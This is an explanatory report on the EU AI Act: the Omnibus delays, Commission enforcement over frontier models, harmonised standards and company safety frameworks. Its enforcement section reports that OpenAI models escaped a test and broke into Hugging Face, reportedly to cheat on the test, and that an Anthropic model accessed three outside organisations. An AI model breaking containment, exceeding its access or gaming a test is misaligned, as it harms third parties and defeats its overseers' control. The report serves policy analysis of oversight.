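| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
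| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply sixteen months later than planned, and those for regulated products twelve months later. For some systems the delay will last much longer. If a company puts a hiring system on the market before December 2027, it can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Software changes often, so many systems will lose this protection fairly soon, but the exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. Systems intended for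 public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to comply, and many national governments had been late in setting up the authorities that would supervise those companies. Applying the rules on time would have raised costs by more than the legislators thought justified.

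The Omnibus also made changes that had little to do with deadlines. It moved AI in machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime to the separate law on machinery safety. It lets companies use sensitive personal data, under conditions, to find and correct bias in more kinds of AI system. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. Small and medium-sized companies get simpler paperwork, and the AI Office gains wider authority over products that developers build on their own models.

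The amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original Act. The EU can change a law quickly when a deadline is close, though postponing a duty is easier than agreeing on a new one. The exception is the ban on intimate images, a new prohibition that legislators made apply within about a year of the Commission's proposal.

### Repair, concession or wasted time

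The official account of the delay as a repair is partly convincing, because the standards were missing. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament's timeline lists only one harmonised standard (a European standard written to support an EU law) published by October 2026. But a company can obey the law without such a standard by showing separately that it meets each requirement, which is more expensive and less certain. The legislators chose to spare companies that expense, so job applicants and borrowers will wait longer for protection.

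Several campaign groups, including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights, see the amendment as deregulation. In a joint analysis, which AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* summarises, they object that the Commission rushed the process and did no proper impact assessment. They warn that companies may now treat the years before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

Missing standards cannot explain some of the changes, which is good evidence for this view. Moving machinery to another law did not help finish any standard, and neither did the change to the public database where companies register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission wanted to drop this registration, but the final text keeps it and asks for less information. However, the amendments also added a new ban and strengthened the AI Office, which would be unlikely in a simple surrender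 to industry. The companies that gained most make machinery or sell high-risk systems, while developers of frontier models got no relief from the chapter that covers them.

Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the amendment from nearly the opposite direction in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that its faults are in its design, which new dates do not change. A single set of standards has to serve hospitals, police forces and schools, so a standard that works for one may be almost meaningless for another. Too few independent assessors are qualified to check products under several EU laws at once. Raposo writes that "the Omnibus gives everyone more time to remain uncertain," but exempts the ban on intimate images from this criticism, praising it as a real fix for a specific gap.

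This is the most accurate reading of the high-risk delay yet, though it slightly overstates the case. The amendment did simplify the assessment of products covered by more than one law, and the extra time is useful if standards bodies and national governments use it to finish their work. But in October 2026, fourteen months before the new deadline, most of the standards were still in development. If they are late again, companies will have the same argument for postponement in 2027 that they had in 2025.

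### Why the frontier rules kept their dates

The Omnibus made a procedural change to Article 56, on codes of practice, but left the duties in Articles 51 to 55 alone. Providers of the most advanced models have had to follow those duties since August 2025, and the National Law Review confirms that they stayed on their original timetable. In August 2026, as planned, the Commission gained the power to enforce them. The chapter that legislators added late in the negotiations took effect 28 months before the high-risk rules for hiring and credit, which had been in the draft from the beginning.

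The frontier rules were much easier to start on time than the high-risk rules because they cover a few large companies and depend mainly on one regulator, the AI Office, which already existed. The high-risk rules cover thousands of companies and depend on dozens of other bodies doing their part on time, including standards committees, independent assessors and authorities in 27 countries. The frontier rules also did not have to wait for a harmonised standard, because providers could use the Code of Practice. By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested a standard for general-purpose models.

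Raposo's complaint about design flaws left unrepaired does apply to one part of the frontier rules, the compute threshold. Raposo objects that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it. A company training a model from scratch can work this out fairly easily, but the objection is fair for a company that relies heavily on data from other companies' models, because it may not know how large those models are.

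The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief national governments on an update, and according to Bertuzzi it preferred to keep the update separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. By April 2026 it had not committed to a change. When enforcement began that August, the threshold was still 10^25.

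## How the EU enforces its rules on frontier models

The European Commission already had a test case when its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

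Both companies were testing their own models, and neither meant to affect a real target. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers accidents like these, because lawmakers wrote it mainly for products that a company puts on sale.

### From a question to a fine

National governments enforce much of the AI Act, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It works through the AI Office and has four main powers.

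| Power | What the Commission can do | What it must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information (Article 91) | Demand the documents a provider has to keep, and other information | That it needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code | That the information it has is insufficient, or that it is investigating a systemic risk in the EU |
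| Measures (Article 93) | Tell the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | That the measure is necessary and appropriate, with an extra test for risk reduction |
| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | That the provider broke the rules or refused to cooperate, intentionally or through negligence |

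The Commission can request information from a company without suspecting a breach, but it must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company then risks a fine for not responding. EU competition law has a similar two-stage procedure.

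The AI Office must consult the AI Board, where national governments are represented, before it evaluates a model. It can evaluate a model without first requesting information if it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific advisers. Access to models was voluntary before August, but the Commission can now require it. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while Anthropic, citing short notice, declined a meeting about its Mythos model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic later offered the agency access to Mythos.

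Read literally, Article 93 sets a more explicit test for demanding safeguards than for taking a model off the market. It lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and EU representation, but not the duties on systemic risk. To demand better safeguards against such a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or recalling a model does not mention an evaluation. In practice a court would expect strong evidence before a recall, so the Commission would probably want an evaluation in both cases.

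The Commission can also fine a company directly for neglecting its systemic-risk duties, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only when turnover is below €500 million. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, a Reuters report, gives the maximum as 7%, but that is the ceiling for uses of AI that the Act bans.

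Negligence may be easier to prove than intent. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, cites outside investigators who found that OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue. If the AI Office confirmed this finding, OpenAI would find it harder to call the July break-in unforeseeable.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the Digital Services Act, which has similar procedures, the Commission took two years to fine the social network X after opening a case in December 2023. If a case about a frontier model took as long, and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, those horizons would grow about a hundredfold before the Commission issued the fine.

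A settlement could be much quicker. A company in talks with the AI Office can offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. The Commission could then enforce a safeguard suited to the newest model without waiting for a new law or technical standard. It would still need enough expertise to judge whether the safeguard would reduce the risk.

### The first requests

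Commission officials were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

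Accounts of who received which questions differ. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. Euractiv reported that the group of more than 30 received questions about copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, also describes a general request with additional questions for providers of the most advanced models, so the safety questions probably went to well under 30 companies.

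The Commission has not named the companies that received requests. Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them, and Virkkunen confirmed to Reuters that Chinese companies had also received requests.

Virkkunen described the requests in two speeches reported by Constantin. On 9 October she told the Commission's scientific advisers that the requests covered three topics, starting with security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she said that "our AI Office has started enforcing these rules" and named the other two topics, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. In August she had told Euractiv that the Commission also wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they respond to outside safety recommendations.

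These questions were about a company's usual practices, and questions about the break-ins followed in the autumn. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

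The Commission confirmed these requests on 25 November. It asked both companies about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). A request for information does not imply that the Commission has found a breach of the rules, so "investigating" may be a strong word for this stage. By early December, the Commission had announced no model evaluations, mandatory measures or fines.

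The AI Office therefore asked formal questions within about five weeks of the Hugging Face break-in becoming public, and asked about the incident itself within about three months. That is quick for a regulator using new powers. But at the latest growth rate, the time horizon nearly doubles in three months, and the office was still collecting answers.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

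The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a model is placed on the market. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU for others to distribute or use.

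Huxiu concludes that these definitions, at least when read together literally, give a company no duty to evaluate an unreleased model or report its accidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market", and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

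The Commission told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Virkkunen told Reuters much the same and rejected the criticism that the rules were already outdated. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told MLex (2026) that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

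The text gives the Commission some good arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission about a large training run also begins before there is anything to sell. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The same recital describes the exemption as covering models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, which is narrower than the definition. But a recital can only help to interpret the articles, which contain the exemption.

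The real-world testing clause is of limited help to the Commission. Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Although their agents reached other companies' systems, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was running such a trial, since both believed that their models were contained.

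The strength of the Commission's case depends on whether the model was already on sale in Europe. If it was, further testing should not remove it from the Act's scope. Accounts of the OpenAI models differ on this point. Stan identifies one of the two as the company's flagship, Sol, while Huxiu treats the models that escaped as unreleased. If a company releases a model after the accident, the AI Office can ask how the company handled the risks during development, but the harm will already have happened.

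The exemption is strongest for a model that a company uses internally and never releases. This is a serious gap because a developer can use its most capable model internally for months while the public uses a weaker one. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a company could challenge that power in court. Until a judge rules, the Commission's reading of the law is plausible for models on their way to market but doubtful for purely internal ones.

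Even if the Commission is right about the law, its remedies are a poor fit. It can order a company to withdraw a model from sale, which achieves nothing if the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also claim to have fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit would like regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problem. Cutting access would be far more useful than a recall against a repeat of the July break-in.

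Other laws may fill part of the gap. Gori points to the Product Liability Directive, an EU law that lets manufacturers argue in their defence that they lost control of a product unwillingly. A court would then have to decide whether an AI company need only say that it never wanted the model to escape, or whether to examine what the company did to prevent the escape. As with negligence law, the case would begin only after someone had suffered damage.

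### Which accidents companies must report

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes

- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or
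- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in at a company that hosts AI models does not obviously fit this list. Damage to its systems might count as serious harm to property, and a leak of personal data might breach fundamental rights, but both depend on what the model did once inside. The definition also refers to an AI system, meaning a finished application, although the duty falls on the provider of the underlying model.

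OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not require one in future cases. Herbosch is one of the Commission's scientific advisers, so this warning comes from a broad supporter of the system.

In an earlier accident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never submitted the report that the Act required. The Act could have required a report only if the reporting duty covers models in testing, so the Commission has in effect already taken a side in the dispute over the exemption.

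Failure to report a serious incident should be easier to punish than poor risk management, because the AI Office would not need to evaluate the model. It would have to prove that a serious incident occurred, that OpenAI failed to report it, and that the failure was at least negligent. OpenAI could reply that the incident did not meet the definition, that the model was exempt, or that the Commission had no power to fine anyone in May. A ruling on the first two points would clarify what every developer has to report.

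The Code of Practice is clearer than the Act. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. But a company that has not signed can rely on the Act's narrower definition.

The largest gap in the reporting duty is that it doesn't cover near misses. If a model escapes from a test and does no damage, the escape doesn't match anything on the Act's list, although a regulator could learn a lot from it. The autumn requests to OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem because they covered all breaches of containment, including harmless ones. The AI Office can use requests like these to learn about accidents outside the reporting duty, but only if it already has a reason to ask.

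### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gave a similar figure in June for all the office's AI safety staff. In August the office wrote to more than 30 companies, so it had roughly one safety specialist per company. If the unit concentrated on the ten to twenty most advanced models, it would have two to four people per model.

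That is enough to read safety documents and ask good follow-up questions, but it does not seem enough to run independent evaluations of several new models at once. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. The Commission plans to pay for some of this help. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in July that the Commission would launch a call to increase the EU's capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

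Outside experts already provide some of the missing skill. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists 60 independent specialists, mostly academics, including Bengio. They serve for two years and advise on evaluation methods and on which models belong in the upper tier. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which gives the Office grounds to open an evaluation. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

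Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the expert panel's alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full powers a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026. For about ten of those twelve months, including when OpenAI's models escaped from the May test, the EU had neither its full enforcement powers nor the experts it had planned to rely on in the meantime.

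Many national governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their own authorities, but this did little harm to the frontier rules because only the Commission enforces them. National authorities could still add to the workload of the panel's 60 experts, since they can ask the experts for help under the regulation that governs the panel, published on EUR-Lex.

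## How European technical standards are made and gain legal force

The AI Act sets goals for high-risk systems and leaves much of the method to technical standards. For example, it requires software that sorts job applications to be appropriately accurate, but does not specify how to measure accuracy or how many errors are acceptable. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Legislators write the "essential requirements" and standards bodies work out the technical details, as the European Commission explained in February 2026 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

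Companies do not have to follow harmonised standards, but they gain a legal advantage if they do. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, whoever follows it gets a presumption of conformity. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. If a regulator suspects that a hiring tool is inaccurate, but its maker has followed a cited standard on accuracy, the regulator has to prove that the tool breaks the law. Without such a standard, the maker has to show that its own method was good enough.

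The presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard covers, so following a cybersecurity standard would not give a company any presumption about the quality of its data. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and the procedure for assessing whether a system conforms to the Act.

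### The steps from request to citation

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, write the standards for the AI Act. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. A standard can stall at any of six steps.

| Step | Who acts | What can hold it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The Commission asks for standards and sets a deadline | The Commission may ask before the law is final, or not ask at all |
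| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 agree on a text | They may disagree, or there may be no established method to write down |
| Public enquiry | Anyone can comment through a national standards body | The experts may have to rewrite a draft that draws serious objections |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies approve or reject the text | Too few of them may support it |
| Assessment | The Commission compares the text with the Act | The text may fall short of what the Act requires |
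| Citation | The Commission publishes a reference in the Official Journal | Until it does, the standard gives no presumption |

The Commission controls the first step and the last two but has little power over the drafting. Its officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers to explain the law and point out problems, but they cannot vote and do not write the text. Once a standard is finished, they check it against criteria that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. For instance, the text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible.

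When the Commission relied on outside consultants for this check, standards often failed it or needed further revision. For AI, the Commission uses its own staff and started reviewing drafts earlier. In February 2025, two months before the finished standards were due, about a dozen officials went through all of them and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

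Even after a standard has been cited, the European Parliament or a national government can formally object to it, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### Forty-one months to the first standard

The Commission sent its request in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The early start gave the experts more time, but they had to write standards for a law that legislators were still changing. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025, after CEN and CENELEC had missed the first deadline in April. The European Parliament gives the new deadline as August 2025, which the two bodies also missed. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national governments on JTC 21's work, gives it as August 2026. Only one standard was ready by August 2026.

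The presentation attributes the delay to the technical complexity of the work, the need for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. JTC 21 is large. More than 160 people attended its meeting in Norway in May 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and runs a public tracker of the AI Act's standards, counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries.

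Using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, might have saved time. The Commission compared it with the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system and rejected it because the two differ in their aims and in what they mean by risk. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm. A company could manage the risks to its own business well and still treat job applicants unfairly. The Commission's objection was reasonable, but it meant that JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

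In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the larger working groups gave final comments. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

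Smith reports heated debates that autumn over working methods, participation and governance, which set speed against consensus and technical quality. The fast track gives most of the committee less influence. JTC 21 could also publish a standard with a real flaw that someone had pointed out during the enquiry, and companies could rely on that version until a new one replaced it. CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are exceptional and temporary, that they consulted the groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

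The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management. National bodies received the draft for comment in autumn 2025, as Prickett reported in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and published it that month. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, so the standard now gives a presumption of conformity.

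The process took 41 months from request to citation. About 29 months passed before the draft was ready for public enquiry, and the remaining steps took about a year, so most of the delay arose in drafting. Handing late drafts to a small group addresses that delay directly, whereas skipping the vote probably saves a few months at most.

EN 18286 sets out how a provider of AI systems should establish and maintain a quality management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities through which it controls its own work. The presumption of conformity covers only the Act's article on quality management, so a provider still has to show in some other way that its system is accurate, robust and secure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it announces, "This standard changes everything." The high-risk rules that the standard supports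 do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to have the delayed standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but in October the others were still being developed.

### Medical devices, radio equipment and cement

EU standards are often late. Smith compares the AI Act with several earlier cases, which suggest that companies can cope without a standard, but that doing so has drawbacks.

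- The Commission began its list of harmonised standards under the current medical device rules in 2021. In January 2026 it was still adding standards on subjects as basic as the biological evaluation of devices and clinical trials, as the title of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (2026) shows. Smith notes that, in the meantime, an approach based on "state-of-the-art" standards came into use.
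- Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025. Nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive assessment by an outside body, when a standard would have let them assess their own products.
- The revision of the main European cement standard, EN 197-1, has dragged on for more than a decade, and the industry has had to find other ways to comply.

Smith remarks that AI may be "a little 'harder' than cement". A more important difference for frontier models is that cement changes slowly, so a standard that arrives ten years late can still describe the cement people are buying. A late standard for frontier models might consist of tests as outdated as ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra already has a perfect score.

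### Why frontier models have no standard

JTC 21's delays concern high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices. The process has not begun for general-purpose models. The AI Act allows harmonised standards for these models, with the same presumption of conformity, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, according to the European Parliament. The Commission refers developers to the voluntary Code of Practice, which gives no presumption. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the first frontier standard would gain legal force in June 2030. Even at the older doubling time of seven months, the time horizon of frontier models would double almost six times between those dates.

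The Commission has a good reason to hesitate. Standards committees are good at writing down what competent engineers already do. A cement standard can specify how strong a sample must be after 28 days because laboratories agree on how to prepare and crush it. Smith observes that the Commission asked JTC 21 for standards in areas with no existing state of the art, and the problem is worse for frontier models. Researchers have no agreed test or pass mark for whether a model would break out of a secure environment. A committee writing a standard for this today would have to do the research itself or settle for wording too general to meet the Commission's own criteria.

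Quality management probably came first because companies in other industries have practised it for decades. A standard for frontier AI could likewise start with procedures for approving a release, keeping records of tests or giving outside evaluators access. Such procedures would go out of date more slowly than any particular test. But they would not determine which capabilities are too dangerous to release, and a company could follow all of them and still run poor evaluations.

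A premature standard could also do harm. If the Commission cited a standard and its tests became outdated as models advanced, a developer that passed them would still be presumed to comply, and the AI Office would have to prove that the developer's model broke the law. The Commission could restrict or withdraw the reference to the standard, but only after noticing the problem and going through another procedure. For the next few years, the AI Office may have more freedom to demand up-to-date safeguards with no harmonised standard than with an outdated one, although developers would be less certain about what the law requires.

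Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an unsuitable text, provided that no suitable standard is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Companies that follow the specifications get the same presumption of conformity. The missed deadlines seem to give the Commission grounds to use this power for at least some high-risk requirements. In February 2026, however, it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

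The Commission cannot yet use Article 41 to set common specifications for frontier models, because it must first have requested a standard. That is a reason to send a request soon, even if the Commission expects the standard to arrive late. Common specifications would not require hundreds of people to agree, but they would not supply the missing knowledge either. The AI Office's few dozen safety specialists would have to choose the tests themselves while also supervising the companies.

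### Who writes the standards

A standard cited in the EU's Official Journal shapes what the law requires in practice, although no legislature votes on it. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law. It also required the Commission to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text. The Commission responded with new guidance and a new template for requests, and it now publishes citations in the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. This makes the standards more accountable and probably slower to produce, because the Commission has to review each text carefully enough to defend it in court.

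CEN and CENELEC sell these texts through their national members, so the public often has to pay to read them. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards, and the Commission refused, citing copyright among other reasons. The EU's General Court sided with the Commission, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed that ruling and found an overriding public interest in disclosure. The European Commission (2024) acknowledged the judgment that October in a decision on medical device standards, and noted that people may request harmonised standards under the EU's access-to-documents law.

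The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public has no right to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On this view, the public could request EN 18286 only from October 2026, too late to influence the text. Outsiders can still read and criticise a nearly finished draft during the public enquiry, but they cannot find out who argued for which clause. If participants use meeting information that is not in the official minutes, the CEN and CENELEC code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's names or employers without consent.

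Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open the committee's minutes to the public.

The Commission's answer on membership was weak. It had no official figures and relied on a survey that JTC 21 launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Some of those independents may be the consultants whose clients the campaigners want to know about. The Commission also told the campaigners that the responsible department held no documents showing where the experts worked. Some of its officials can access JTC 21's files, but the membership list gives only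 the national body that appointed each expert. Outsiders therefore cannot check either side's account of who is in the majority.

There is better evidence that other interests have some influence. An organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management standards. ANEC, which represents consumers, helped with EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives these groups modest funding. ANEC gets about €1.37 million a year for its work on all standards, and ETUC gets €366,000.

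The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their work and is trying to involve more of civil society. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, so when she made the decision public two days later, she titled the announcement *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not oblige anyone to publish a membership list, and no court judgment does either. In April, Anjinho had pointed out that the Court of Justice has never decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how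 the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)).

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that only people with technical and industrial experience can turn legal requirements into usable specifications, and that companies are the standards' main users. This is a good reason to include engineers, since a committee without them would probably write tests that nobody could run. But it does not justify secrecy about who employs them, because their knowledge is just as useful when the public knows. Openness would matter even more in a standard for frontier models, since most people who have trained one work for the handful of companies that the standard would cover.

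## What AI companies promise in their own safety policies, and whether they keep it

Frontier models have no technical standard, so their developers write the most detailed rules about them. In a typical safety framework, the company names a capability that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes how capable a model would have to be for the danger to become serious. If tests show that a model has reached that threshold, the company has to add safeguards or stop.

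METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. All twelve companies explain how they can update their policies, but only eight give conditions for halting development. Seven cover elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do during testing. Without it, a dangerous model can look harmless because the testers prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools.

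### One threshold in practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra was its first model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The finding obliged OpenAI to use stronger safeguards, and the company has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

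A threshold like this targets the danger itself, but it is harder to check than the AI Act's compute threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI could have worked out whether Astra was Critical. The framework also doesn't specify how much risk remains once OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" it. The people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to sell it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

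### From the White House to three frameworks

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models before release, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and publish what their models can and cannot do. They did not promise to stop if a test went badly. Anthropic made that kind of promise in a framework it published in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted a similar framework later that year.

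At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. OpenAI said at the time that the commitments matched steps it had already taken. The commitments mostly confirmed what the leading developers were already doing, and probably had the most effect on companies that had no framework yet.

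The three best-known frameworks now differ mainly in what a threshold triggers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 3.0 (February 2026), revised three times by May | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Thresholds | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI, one for automated research | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels, with additional "tracked" levels in some fields |
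| What a threshold triggers | Safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, alongside stricter recommendations for the whole industry | No deployment at High until OpenAI has reduced the risk; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Plans to reduce the risk, and an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Google DeepMind, mainly by internal judgement |

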